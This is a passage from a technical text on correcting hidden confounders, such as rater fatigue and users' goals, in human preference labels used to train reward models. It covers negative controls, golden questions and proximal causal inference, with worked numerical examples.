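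Raters can drift even when items are in random order. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, used two annotators. One of them marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. According to the study, when items are in random order, this drift raises the rate of annoyance for all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups are less affected. Reward models have less protection because they learn from the absolute level of the ratings.

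*SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators from preferences, randomised the order of 200 comparisons separately for each group of annotators and let people take breaks. The random order keeps fatigue from being concentrated in any particular kind of comparison. But if everyone in a group follows the same order, they all reach a given pair at the same point in the session, and a majority vote will not remove any fatigue they share by then. A separate order for each rater would spread that fatigue across pairs.

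*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a recommender system that accounts for annotators' mood and fatigue, and tests it on simulated annotators. If a platform used such a system to send difficult comparisons to fresh raters, those labels would probably be better, but rater state would no longer be independent of difficulty. Rater state would then be a hidden confounder unless the platform kept its fatigue estimates. With those estimates, an analyst could adjust for it, provided that enough tired raters had also judged difficult pairs.

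Fatigue can confound a comparison only if it is present before the pair appears. Reading a long response can also tire the rater, but that fatigue is an effect of the comparison, and adjusting for it would remove part of people's reaction to long responses. Fatigue measured after the rater has read the pair includes both kinds, so it is safer to use information from earlier in the session, such as the time since the last break.

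### Users who write their own prompts

Chat services often ask users to choose between two answers to a question they just typed. The user's goal is a confounder here, as with the medical experts, even if the service picks the two answers at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imitated this structure in their HH-RLHF experiment by varying how closely the rater's objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, matched the type of prompt.

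The experiment used six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. In the first, objective and prompt type were unrelated, matching in 50% of examples. The share rose in steps to 100%, as in the original data. The basic reward model took the objective as an extra input. A second model computed one shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate output for each objective. A third, adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from that representation, and training penalised the representation when the prediction was correct. The aim was to stop the model from treating prompt type as a reason for the preference.

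The table gives accuracy in per cent on new examples for four of the six training sets.

| Matched in training | Tested on | Basic | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mismatched | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 70% | Mismatched | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 90% | Mismatched | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | Mismatched | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| 50% | Matched | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 70% | Matched | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
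| 90% | Matched | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 100% | Matched | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

As the match became closer, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched examples fell by 10 points, while its accuracy on matched examples rose by 2. A developer who tested only on data collected the same way as the training data would have seen a slight improvement. The adversarial model did best on mismatched examples as long as training included some of them, but lost this advantage when training included none.

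Every model in the study received the true objective, so the study does not test a correction for a hidden confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real datasets rarely record users' objectives, and suggest inferring them from users' stated reasons, demographics or past interactions. Each of these would measure the objective imperfectly, so it could serve as a proxy.

### The average over rater states and the rested rater

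A correction needs a target preference, the judgement that the corrected data should represent. There are two natural choices when the hidden variable is a rater state. The all-states target is the average over the states in which the workforce actually labels:

P_all(x, y, y') = Σ_u P(L = 1 | x, y, y', u) · P(u).

The rested-rater target is the share of raters who would choose y if all of them were rested:

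P_rested(x, y, y') = P(L = 1 | x, y, y', u = rested).

The second formula assumes that rested raters have the same tastes as everyone else. If part-time raters are more often rested and prefer different answers, an analyst also has to account for that difference.

Removing confounding yields the all-states target. For the difficult prompts in the routing example, this raises the careful answer's share from 64% to 70%, but rested raters would have given it 80%. The corresponding reward gaps are 0.58, 0.85 and 1.39, so a perfect correction for confounding moves the reward gap only about a third of the way to its value for rested raters.

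The all-states target also depends on working conditions. If the vendor shortened its shifts and the share of labels from tired raters fell from 50% to 25%, the average would rise from 70% to 75%, even if raters' preferences when rested and when tired stayed the same. Two datasets from the same raters can therefore have different all-states targets even when neither is confounded.

A rested rater's judgement is usually the better target for checking a proof or spotting a factual error, where tiredness mostly causes mistakes. It is less clearly the better target for tone or length, because many users are tired when they ask for help and may share a tired rater's preference for brief answers. Similarly, a calm rater may misjudge what a distressed user needs. Statistical methods cannot determine which state should count, and if the developer doesn't choose, the data will reflect whatever mixture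 of states the work schedule produced.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, target the preference a person would express without cognitive bias. A language model estimates how likely it is that each recorded choice reflects such a bias, and training gives suspect choices less influence. In their main tests, simulated labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four, and models trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained the ordinary way. The target was clear because one of the two datasets had known right answers and the other came with a measure of bias. Ordinary preference data have neither, so the language model's estimates of bias would partly define the target.

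Estimating rested raters' judgements also takes more information than estimating the average over all rater states, because proxies for fatigue do not by themselves indicate which hidden state counts as rested. Rested raters must also have judged every relevant kind of comparison. If difficult prompts arrive only at the end of a shift, the labels contain no rested judgements of them, and an analyst could only extrapolate from easier prompts.

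## Negative controls for detecting distorted labels

Developers rarely record fatigue or other rater states, but they can check for associations that should not exist. Suppose raters fail more attention checks just before difficult comparisons than just before easy ones. The difficult comparisons cannot be the cause, because the raters had not seen them yet. If the pattern is too strong to be chance, something else must link failed checks to difficult comparisons, such as a platform that saves difficult prompts for the end of a shift. Epidemiologists would call the attention check a negative control.

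### Two kinds of negative control

A negative control outcome (W) is a variable that the treatment A cannot affect but that shares the hidden causes linking A to the label L. A negative control exposure (Z) shares the same hidden causes but cannot affect the label except through the treatment. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, stress that both parts of the definition matter. If the control does not share the hidden causes, it will show no association however biased the labels are.

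With U for the hidden variable, Liu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference*, write the independence conditions as

Z ⊥ L | A, U and W ⊥ (A, Z) | U,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given". Z may still affect A, and W may affect L. To run a test, the analyst repeats the main analysis with the control in place of the real variable, looking for an association between A and W, or between Z and L among comparisons with the same A.

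Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratories, where experimenters repeat a procedure without its active ingredient. If the result still appears, the ingredient did not cause it.

For example, vaccinated older people die less often during the influenza season than unvaccinated ones, which suggests that the vaccine protects them. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) studied 72,527 people aged 65 and over, and also compared the two groups' risk of death outside the season, when the vaccine has little to prevent. Vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of unvaccinated people before the season, 0.56 times during it, and 0.74 times after it. The association was therefore strongest before influenza arrived, probably because healthier people were more likely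 to get vaccinated. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses did not reduce the bias, and the bias before the season was large enough to explain the whole association during it.

Negative controls are easy to confuse with placebos, placebo tests and gold-standard labels. A placebo is an inert treatment that an experimenter gives to people, whereas a negative control is often a variable already in the data. Economists and political scientists also run "placebo tests". According to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, they have no agreed definition of the term, but some use it for much the same check as a negative control. A gold-standard label is the correct answer to a comparison and shows how often raters are wrong, whereas a negative control requires only a known absence of effect.

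An instrumental variable resembles a negative control exposure more closely, since both can affect the outcome only through the treatment. But an instrument must also be unrelated to the hidden confounder, as Huang and McCartan explain in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2026). They discuss a study of whether secret-police surveillance affected protest in communist Poland. The study's instrument was the number of local priests who collaborated with the police. If the Church had sent the priests it trusted most to towns with a history of protest, this number would no longer be a valid instrument, but it could still be a valid treatment-side proxy. In labelling, a random number that decides which comparison a rater receives is an instrument, while the number of hours the rater worked that day would be a negative control exposure.

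### Candidate controls in labelling

Epidemiologists usually have to find negative controls in existing records, but a labelling platform can create its own. The suggestions below about identical responses, swapped order and session position are based on reasoning from the definitions, not on experimental results.

The platform could show a rater two copies of the same response side by side. Neither copy is better or longer, so a consistent preference for the left-hand copy must come from the layout or from habit. If that preference is stronger before some kinds of comparison than before others, rater state probably differs between them too. However, a tired rater's preference for short or soothing answers cannot show up when both answers are the same, so this control may not be affected by the hidden influence that distorts real labels. Raters who click at random also pass the test, because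 they choose each side half the time. And many raters will notice that the responses are identical and treat the pair as a test.

Showing a pair a second time with left and right swapped avoids that problem, because the responses differ. If the platform randomises the side on which each response appears, side is a poor negative control because it shares no hidden causes with other variables. It can show that raters favour one position, but not that there is a confounder. A more useful control is whether a rater chooses a different response after the swap, because tired or careless raters should do so more often. However, a rater who sees both versions may remember their first choice and repeat it, which hides the inconsistency. Using a different rater for each version avoids this, but a difference in taste can then look like inconsistency.

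Raters could also judge two responses against a prompt that neither one answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *RRM* that any preference that remains under the wrong prompt measures how much features such as length, bold type or stock phrases sway the rater. They built extra pairs from 700,000 existing ones by matching prompts with responses to other prompts, and assigned the labels by rule rather than collecting judgements from people. A response to the right prompt beats a response to another prompt, and two responses to other prompts tie. Training on these extra pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the resulting policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5%.

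The tie rule assumes that responses lose all their merit when paired with a different prompt, but they can still be clear and courteous. A rater who picks the clearer of two irrelevant answers is therefore not necessarily biased. The wrong-prompt choice is also not a negative control outcome for length, because length can affect it directly. It could be one for relevance to the original prompt, which should not affect a choice made under a different prompt.

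Position in the session is a natural negative control exposure for fatigue. Among similar comparisons, the fiftieth should get the same label as the fifth unless the rater has changed. But practice also changes raters, and so does memory of earlier responses, as the Estonian annotator noticed with subjective texts. If U stands for fatigue alone, practice and memory violate the condition that position affects the label only through U. Position also fails as a control if the vendor changes the instructions partway through.

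### Golden questions

Catch pairs, also called golden questions, have a known better answer. Strictly speaking, they are positive controls, because a careful rater should show a clear preference. Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls may be better at detecting errors that shrink a real difference. A rater's result on a catch pair can still serve as a negative control outcome for the next comparison, because that comparison cannot affect a result already recorded.

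Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that golden questions need near-certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. To find them, the team scored unlabelled pairs with a reward model and kept the ones where its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

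They then compared these golden questions with a standard survey check, which tells people to pick a particular option, in an experiment with 90 raters. For each type of check, they split the raters into those who got every check right and those who got at least one wrong, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the other pairs. The gap was larger for the golden questions, probably because people can spot the standard check's instruction without reading the responses.

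One of the team's models of low effort also gives a possible correction. In this model, a rater pays attention with probability θ and otherwise picks at random, so the chance of passing a catch pair is θ + (1 − θ)/2. If the pass rate is 90%, θ is 0.8. If 70% of the labels on an ordinary pair favour y, the share among attentive raters is then (0.70 − 0.10)/0.8, or 75%. This holds only if raters are as attentive on ordinary pairs as on catch pairs, and if inattentive raters choose at random rather than, for example, picking the longer answer.

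Paid raters who would pass the checks comfortably may also adapt by doing just enough to pass, which saves effort but keeps them near the threshold, where luck decides the result. The team proved that, even under the best bonus scheme that still motivates the desired effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Increasing n from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the variance by only slightly more than half. If raters' effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially with n.

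Golden questions are much better at detecting low effort than at detecting a shared taste. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' confident predictions mostly followed length. If a reward model is used to choose the golden questions, the longer response may usually be the one marked correct, and a rater who simply prefers longer responses will pass. Questions with near-certain answers are also easy, so moderately tired raters may still get them right.

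### What a test result means

An association between the treatment and the control that is too large to be due to chance shows that something the analysis has not accounted for connects them, but not what it is. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) gives selection, measurement error and missing data as possible explanations other than confounding. For example, if a platform removes raters who fail several checks, the remaining raters may show associations that the full workforce would not. The treatment may also affect the control, contrary to the analyst's assumption. Even if a hidden cause is responsible, it may not distort the labels, since tired raters could fail attention checks but still choose the same responses as they would when rested.

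Researchers who use a negative control therefore need to argue that it shares the relevant hidden causes, but they rarely do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, and only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should have the same sources of bias as the variable of interest.

Null results are even harder to interpret. Two biases can cancel, as when practice raises pass rates over a session while fatigue lowers them. The test may also be too weak to detect a bias. In the earlier routing example, tired raters supplied 80% of the labels on difficult prompts and 20% of those on easy ones, which produced a false gap of 12 percentage points in support for the careful answer. If rested raters pass 95% of catch pairs and tired raters pass 85%, the pass rate is 87% before difficult comparisons and 93% before easy ones. Assuming independent results,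 an analyst would need about 390 catch pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

If tired raters instead pass 93% of catch pairs, the pass rates differ by only 1.2 points, and the test needs about 6,100 catch pairs in each group. The bias in the labels is still 12 points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn specifically about cases like this, where a small bias in the control accompanies a large one in the outcome. A developer should decide in advance how large a difference in the labels would matter, then calculate the difference in the control that would accompany it.

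Researchers can also use many controls at once. Bots and colleagues describe a method that estimates the "effects" of dozens of exposures known to have none, fits a normal distribution to the results, and tests the estimate of interest against that distribution instead of against zero. The original work used 37 controls in one drug study and 67 in another. The method reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, and it works only if the controls cover the range of biases in the question of interest.

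### Correcting a bias with one control

The simplest correction subtracts the control's association from the main one. In the routing example, the catch pairs differ by 6 points and the labels by 12, so subtraction removes half the bias. It would remove all the bias only if tiredness lowered the pass rate by 20 points, as much as it lowers support for the careful answer. Difference-in-differences makes this assumption and usually uses an earlier measurement of the same outcome as its control.

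The influenza figures show how far subtraction can go wrong. On a ratio scale, the equivalent is division, and dividing 0.56 by 0.39 gives 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. But the bias seems to have faded over the year, since the ratio rose to 0.74 after the season. If the bias during the season was about midway between 0.39 and 0.74, at 0.54, the corrected ratio is 1.04, which is close to no effect.

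Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *The Control Outcome Calibration Approach for Causal Inference With Unobserved Confounding*, replaces the assumption of equal bias with a different one. Suppose a chat service lets users turn formatting on (A = 1) or off (A = 0), and developers want to know whether formatting makes people more likely to choose answer y. People who turn it on may have preferred y anyway. Write L₀ for the choice a user would make without formatting. As a control, let W = 1 if the user, before choosing a setting, preferred a plain-text summary of y. The method assumes that

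W ⊥ A | L₀.

This means that among people who would make the same choice without formatting, those who turned formatting on and those who left it off were equally likely to have preferred the summary of y.

Suppose 60% of the users without formatting choose y, and 75% of those with it. Among users without formatting, W = 1 for 80% of those who choose y and for 30% of the rest. Among users with formatting, W = 1 for 65%. If q is the share of this last group who would have chosen y without formatting, then

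0.65 = 0.80q + 0.30(1 − q), so q = (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70.

Formatting therefore raised the share choosing y from 70% to 75% among the people who used it. The raw comparison gives an estimate of 15 points, and subtracting the control's 5-point difference reduces it to 10. Subtraction removes too little of the bias because the summary is a noisy measure of L₀.

For continuous outcomes, Tchetgen Tchetgen's original method also required the treatment to have the same effect on everyone. *Single Proxy Control* (Park, Richardson and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) removed this requirement with a bridge function, which rescales the control so that its average, given L₀, equals L₀. In the formatting example, the function assigns 1.4 to users with W = 1 and −0.6 to the others. Its average is 1 among people who would choose y without formatting, 0 among those who would not, and 0.70 among the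 users who turned formatting on.

Park and colleagues applied their method to the Zika outbreak in Brazil. In 2016, the badly affected state of Pernambuco had 3.4 more births per 1,000 people than Rio Grande do Sul, which had few cases. Using birth rates from before the outbreak as controls, they estimated that Zika had reduced births in Pernambuco by 1.8 to 2.4 per 1,000 people. The key assumption is that if we knew what a place's 2016 birth rate would have been without Zika, its earlier birth rates would not help us predict whether the virus hit it. We cannot test this assumption with the data.

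Calibration can also make an estimate much less precise. In a study of 39 people, Tchetgen Tchetgen estimated how eating fish contaminated with mercury affected chromosome damage. The estimate rose from 1.70 to 4.14 after calibration, but its 95% confidence interval widened from 0.43–2.97 to 0.08–8.19.

The assumption is especially demanding for preference labels. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show, in a linear model with two hidden causes, that calibration is unbiased only if both causes affect the control and the outcome in the same proportions. For example, if expertise and fatigue both affect the labels, calibrating with a control that responds mainly to fatigue will give a biased result. They also show that random error in the outcome biases the result, and a single choice between two responses is a very noisy measure of a rater's state.

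This can fail badly, as the routing example shows. Among raters on easy comparisons, the catch-pair pass rate is 93.42% for those who chose the careful answer and 91.67% for the rest. Before difficult comparisons, it is 87%. The calibration formula therefore estimates the share as (87 − 91.67)/(93.42 − 91.67), or about −2.7, when the true value is 0.64. Two raters who make the same choice can still differ in how tired they are, so the choice does not account for the link between catch pairs and difficulty. A more sensitive catch pair would not help, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. With a second proxy, the analyst no longer needs to use the label as a stand-in for the hidden variable.

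## Identifying a preference with two proxies

A failed catch pair suggests that a rater was tired, but it doesn't show how much tiredness changes the rater's other choices. In the routing example, subtracting the catch-pair difference removed only half of the bias because tiredness affected the labels twice as much as the pass rate. With a second proxy, an analyst can estimate this ratio from the data without knowing which raters were tired.

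### Fresh and tired raters

Suppose raters pick their own comparisons from a queue. They are fresh for half the comparisons and tired for the other half, and nobody records which. Let A = 1 if the two responses differ greatly in length and A = 0 if they differ only slightly, and let L = 1 if the rater chooses the longer one. Tired raters pick pairs with a large length gap more often, perhaps because one response is quick to read. They also choose the longer response more often, whatever the gap.

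The data contain two proxies for tiredness. Z = 1 if the comparison came late in the session, and W = 1 if the rater failed a catch pair just before it. Within each rater state, A, Z and W are independent of one another.

| Probability | Fresh | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Large length gap (A = 1) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Late in the session (Z = 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Failed catch pair (W = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
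| Longer response chosen, small gap | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Longer response chosen, large gap | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Whether or not raters are tired, a large gap makes them 5 percentage points more likely to choose the longer response. Averaged over the two states, the longer response should win 65% of the time when the gap is large and 60% when it is small. The recorded shares are 69% and 56%, a difference of 13 points, because tired raters judged 70% of the large-gap pairs and only 30% of the small-gap pairs. Calculating the difference separately for early and late comparisons, then averaging the two results, lowers it only to 10.4 points. Adding the catch pair as a second ordinary control lowers it to 9.6 points.

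To do better, the analyst has to use the two proxies differently. These are the averages that appear in the data:

| Comparisons | Longer response chosen | Catch pair failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap, early | 0.519 | 0.139 |
| Small gap, late | 0.626 | 0.353 |
| Large gap, early | 0.624 | 0.247 |
| Large gap, late | 0.731 | 0.461 |

For a given gap size, the failure rate on catch pairs is 0.214 higher late in the session than early, and the share choosing the longer response is 0.107 higher. If time in the session matters only because it makes people tired, then tiredness affects the labels half as much as it affects catch pairs. At a given time, the failure rate is 0.109 higher for large gaps than for small ones, and the share choosing the longer response is 0.104 higher. The gap cannot have caused the extra failures, because raters answered the catch pair first, so the raters of large-gap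 pairs must have been more tired. That difference in tiredness explains half of 0.109, or 0.054, of the 0.104 difference in the labels. The remaining 0.05 is the true effect of the gap.

This method grew out of research on measurement error. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, studied how to recover an effect when only a noisy measurement of the confounder is available. With one measurement, an analyst generally needs to know its error rates, which here means how often fresh and tired raters fail catch pairs. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which analysts can use proxies to recover the effect without an outside study of those error rates. With two proxies, they work out the error rates first.

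Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that an analyst can recover the average effect even when the data do not determine the error rates. Their result also allows the outcome-side proxy to affect the outcome directly, which Kuroki and Pearl's general result does not. In labelling, such an effect would occur if the platform warned raters after a failed catch pair and the warning made them read the next responses more carefully.

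### The assumptions for preference labels

Let L(a) be the label that a rater would give to a comparison of kind a. The method assumes the following:

- Consistency, as before: L = L(a) when A = a.
- No hidden confounding given U: L(a) ⊥ A | U. Equally tired raters who picked different comparisons do not differ systematically in what they would choose.
- Positivity given U: P(A = a | U) > 0. Fresh raters and tired raters both judge some pairs of each kind.
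- A valid treatment-side proxy: Z ⊥ L | A, U. Time in the session affects the label only through tiredness and the kind of comparison.
- A valid outcome-side proxy: W ⊥ (A, Z) | U. Equally tired raters fail catch pairs equally often, whatever the time and whatever comparison comes next.
- Existence of a bridge function: some function h(W, a) has the same average as the label, for each kind of comparison and each value of Z.
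- Completeness: within each kind of comparison, Z varies enough with U that no part of U's influence can average to zero at every value of Z.

If the developers also record the topic of the prompt or the rater's language, the conditions only need to hold among comparisons that share those values.

The platform can schedule large-gap pairs for the end of the session because Z is allowed to affect A. But giving easier pairs to people who had just failed a catch pair would break the condition on W, which must not affect A.

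Nobody can test these independence conditions directly, because they refer to the hidden variable. *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Unmeasured Confounding and Proxies* (Ai and Shan, 2025) points out that timing can help to justify them. For instance, studies of air pollution and hospital admissions have used earlier admissions as the outcome-side proxy, since later pollution cannot have caused them. A catch pair that comes before the comparison has the same advantage.

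Sometimes a proxy can serve as either Z or W. *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference* (Ringlein, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a proxy "disconnected" if, given U, it is independent of both the treatment and the outcome. Both proxies in the example are disconnected, and swapping them gives the same 0.65 and 0.60. If the platform started scheduling large gaps late in the session, time in the session could serve only as Z. Conversely, *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that a variable with a direct effect on the outcome may be acceptable as W but not as Z.

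Including more in U, such as mood, expertise, taste and time pressure as well as tiredness, makes the condition of no hidden confounding more plausible, but the proxies then have to capture all of these too. Ringlein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to settle on a specific account of the confounding before they choose proxies. In one vaccine study they describe, the hidden variable was health-seeking behaviour, and the proxies were medical visits for ringworm and for injuries, both of which depend partly on how readily a person sees a doctor.

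### From the bridge function to the average preference

The bridge function turns the catch-pair result into a noisy substitute for the label. For each kind of comparison a, it has to satisfy

E[L − h(W, a) | A = a, Z] = 0.

Everything in this equation except h comes from the data. In the example, h has two unknown values for large gaps, h(0, 1) after a passed catch pair and h(1, 1) after a failed one. The early and late comparisons give one equation each:

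0.753 · h(0, 1) + 0.247 · h(1, 1) = 0.624

0.539 · h(0, 1) + 0.461 · h(1, 1) = 0.731.

The solution is h(0, 1) = 0.50 and h(1, 1) = 1.00. For small gaps, the same calculation gives 0.45 and 0.95, so a single formula covers all four values:

h(W, A) = 0.45 + 0.5W + 0.05A.

To see why this function is useful, define g_a(u) as the error that the bridge function would make for raters in state u:

g_a(u) = E[L | A = a, U = u] − E[h(W, a) | U = u].

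An analyst cannot compute this error, but the bridge equation restricts it. Splitting the equation by rater state gives

Σ_u g_a(u) · P(u | A = a, Z = z) = 0 for every z.

This step uses both proxy conditions, which together imply that only the mix of states changes with z. Z does not affect the label once A and U are fixed, so raters in state u have the same average label early and late. W depends on neither A nor Z once U is fixed, so the average of h(W, a) for these raters is also the same in every group.

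Completeness then implies that g_a(u) is zero for every state. Among large-gap pairs in the example, tired raters judged 37% of the early ones and 90% of the late ones. Writing g(fresh) and g(tired) for the two errors, we need

0.63 · g(fresh) + 0.37 · g(tired) = 0

0.10 · g(fresh) + 0.90 · g(tired) = 0,

and only zeros satisfy both. The average of the bridge function therefore matches the preference in each state separately. Fresh raters fail 10% of catch pairs, and 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.1 is 0.55. Tired raters fail half of them, and 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.75.

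So far, this describes only the comparisons that raters happened to judge. Consistency and the absence of hidden confounding given U connect it to the potential labels, since together they make E[L | A = a, U = u] equal to E[L(a) | U = u]. Positivity ensures that the data contain such comparisons for every state. Averaging over the states then gives

E[L(a)] = E[h(W, a)].

Raters failed 30% of catch pairs overall, so the average preference is 0.65 (0.50 + 0.5 × 0.3) for large gaps and 0.60 for small ones.

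Only the bridge function's averages over W are meaningful. Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* that the function is not itself a preference. Its value is 1.00 for raters who failed the catch pair and then saw a large gap, but only 73% of them chose the longer response. In other examples, its values can fall below 0 or above 1.

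For two-valued proxies, Miao and colleagues also give a formula that does not use h. It averages the early and late labels, weighted so that the average failure rate equals the overall rate of 0.30. For large gaps, the weights are 0.75 for early comparisons and 0.25 for late ones. Ordinary adjustment for time in the session weights each by one half. This leaves too many tired raters in the average, because tired raters pick more of the large-gap pairs both early and late in the session.

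### Whether the proxies carry enough information

With two rater states and two-valued proxies, completeness means that, within each gap size, the share of tired raters differs between early and late comparisons. An analyst can partly check this, because Miao and colleagues show that correlation between Z and W within each level of A is enough in this case. But the check depends on the assumption that only two rater states matter.

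Suppose instead that raters can be fresh, tired or distressed. Fresh raters judged 50% of the early large-gap pairs and 20% of the late ones, and tired and distressed raters each judged half of the rest at both times. Tired and distressed raters fail catch pairs equally often, but 80% of tired raters choose the longer response, compared with 60% of distressed raters. The bridge function then gives 70% for both, which is 10 points too low for tired raters and 10 points too high for distressed raters. These errors cancel among both early and late comparisons, so the bridge equation holds exactly.

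The average is still wrong if the two states are not equally common across all comparisons. With 40% tired and 25% distressed raters overall, the estimate is 1.5 points too low. As an estimate of what tired raters prefer, it is 10 points too low. Dividing the session into three periods could expose the problem. This would give three equations for the two unknown values of h, and if the balance of tired and distressed raters changed over the session, usually no solution would fit all three.

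Ringlein and colleagues recommend starting with two necessary but not sufficient conditions for completeness. The proxies must be associated with U within each level of the treatment, and Z must have at least as many categories as U, or at least as many dimensions if the variables are continuous. The categories of an unobserved variable can be hard to count. In their example of education, the relevant difference might be finishing school, the highest degree or every additional year. Tiredness poses the same problem because it could be a single scale of alertness or a mixture of boredom, eye strain and low mood.

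The method can handle many hidden causes if they all act through a simpler variable. For example, poor sleep, a heavy workload and a noisy office can all affect labels only through alertness. Vlassis, Hebda and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Proximal Causal Learning with Many Hidden Confounders* that the formula still holds for some causal structures with many more hidden causes than the proxies have categories. In two simulations with additional hidden variables, their estimates were on average within 0.2% of the true effect, while ordinary regression was off by 10% to 11%.

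When U varies continuously, completeness requires that no two different functions of U have the same average at every value of Z. *Debiased inference for proximal dose-response function* (2026) expresses this condition by requiring the averaging operation to be injective. Many standard models, including those based on the normal distribution, meet the condition. Positivity also becomes more demanding if the treatment is the length gap in words. Garriga and colleagues assume that people in every hidden state have some chance of receiving every treatment level in the range.

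Completeness of Z ensures that any solution to the bridge equation gives the right average, but not that a solution exists. If fresh and tired raters failed catch pairs equally often, h would have the same average in both states, so no h could reproduce the 20-point difference in their labels. Miao and colleagues guarantee a solution by adding some technical conditions and requiring completeness in the other direction too, so that W varies enough with Z.

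The solution may not be unique. If each rater answers two catch pairs with the same failure rates, an analyst can base h on the first result, the second or their average, which gives three different functions with the same mean. Instability is a harder problem. Small errors in the observed averages can cause large errors in h, especially when the proxies are weak.

### The preference of fresh raters

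Averaging h over all catch-pair results gives the all-states target, here 65% for large gaps. But the derivation also showed that the bridge function matches the preference in each state separately, so an analyst can average it over a different mix of states. Suppose the developers test a group of people who are known to be fresh, for example at the start of a shift after a day off, and the group fails 10% of its catch pairs. Averaging h over that failure rate gives

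0.50 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55,

which is the preference of fresh raters for large gaps. For small gaps, the result is 0.50.

The reference group does not have to label any ordinary comparisons. With 400 catch pairs, the standard error of its failure rate is 1.5 percentage points, which adds only 0.75 points of uncertainty to the estimated preference. The developers could then apply the result to every kind of comparison in the main dataset if fresh raters had judged some of each kind.

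*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Several source groups have data on the treatment, the outcome and one proxy, while a target group has data only on the proxy. If the groups differ only in how common each hidden state is, and the source groups differ enough from one another, the data determine the treatment's effect in the target group. Early and late comparisons could serve as the source groups here, and the known fresh raters as the target group. *Proximal indirect comparison* (2024) uses related methods for drug trials whose patients differ in unrecorded ways, and *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) uses them for prediction under changed conditions.

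This step adds three assumptions about the reference group:

- Its members really are fresh. If a quarter of them were tired, the group would fail 20% of its catch pairs, and the estimate would be 0.60 instead of 0.55.
- Catch pairs work the same way for them as for fresh raters in the main data. A more experienced group might fail only 4%, which would lower the estimate to 0.52 even though the fresh raters in the data choose the longer response 55% of the time.
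- When fresh, raters in the main data prefer what the reference group prefers. Otherwise, the result describes the original raters when fresh, and not the people in the reference group.

The developers need the third assumption only if they want to draw conclusions about the reference group, not if they want to know how their existing workforce would judge when fresh.

The estimate for fresh raters is also less precise. Among large-gap pairs, the failure rate was 25% early and 46% late, so no mixture of the two groups has a failure rate of 10%. Matching that rate requires weights of 1.69 on the early labels and −0.69 on the late ones. The sampling error from the labels is then about 2.3 times as large as for the all-states average, before counting the uncertainty in the failure rates. This estimate is an extrapolation, so it relies on the bridge function being correct beyond the mixtures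 of raters in the data.

### From probabilities to rewards

A reward model requires reward gaps, but the bridge function h gives probabilities. An analyst has to average the values of h before converting them, because a single value of 1.00 corresponds to an infinite reward gap. For large gaps, the average is 0.65, and its log-odds give a reward gap of 0.62 in favour of the longer response.

Averaging the raters' own reward gaps gives nearly the same value here, 0.65, but the two methods can rank responses differently. Suppose fresh raters supply 80% of the labels and choose y 65% of the time, while tired raters supply 20% and choose y 2% of the time. The pooled share for y is 52.4%, which slightly favours y, but the average reward gap is −0.28, which favours the other response.

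Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, citing earlier work, that averaging probabilities amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count when there are more than two responses. This rule ranks each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives, so a response that most raters slightly prefer can rank above one that a minority needs badly.

Averaging can also produce preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose fresh raters give three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, while tired raters are indifferent, and each state supplies half of the labels. The pooled probability that the first response beats the second is 0.69, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.80. The gap between the second and the third is the same. If the model held for the pooled labels, the gap between the first and the third would be 1.60, but the pooled probability for that pair is 0.74, which corresponds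 to a gap of 1.05. No single set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though fresh and tired raters each follow the model exactly. The scores that a reward model learns from the corrected labels will therefore depend on which comparisons are most common.

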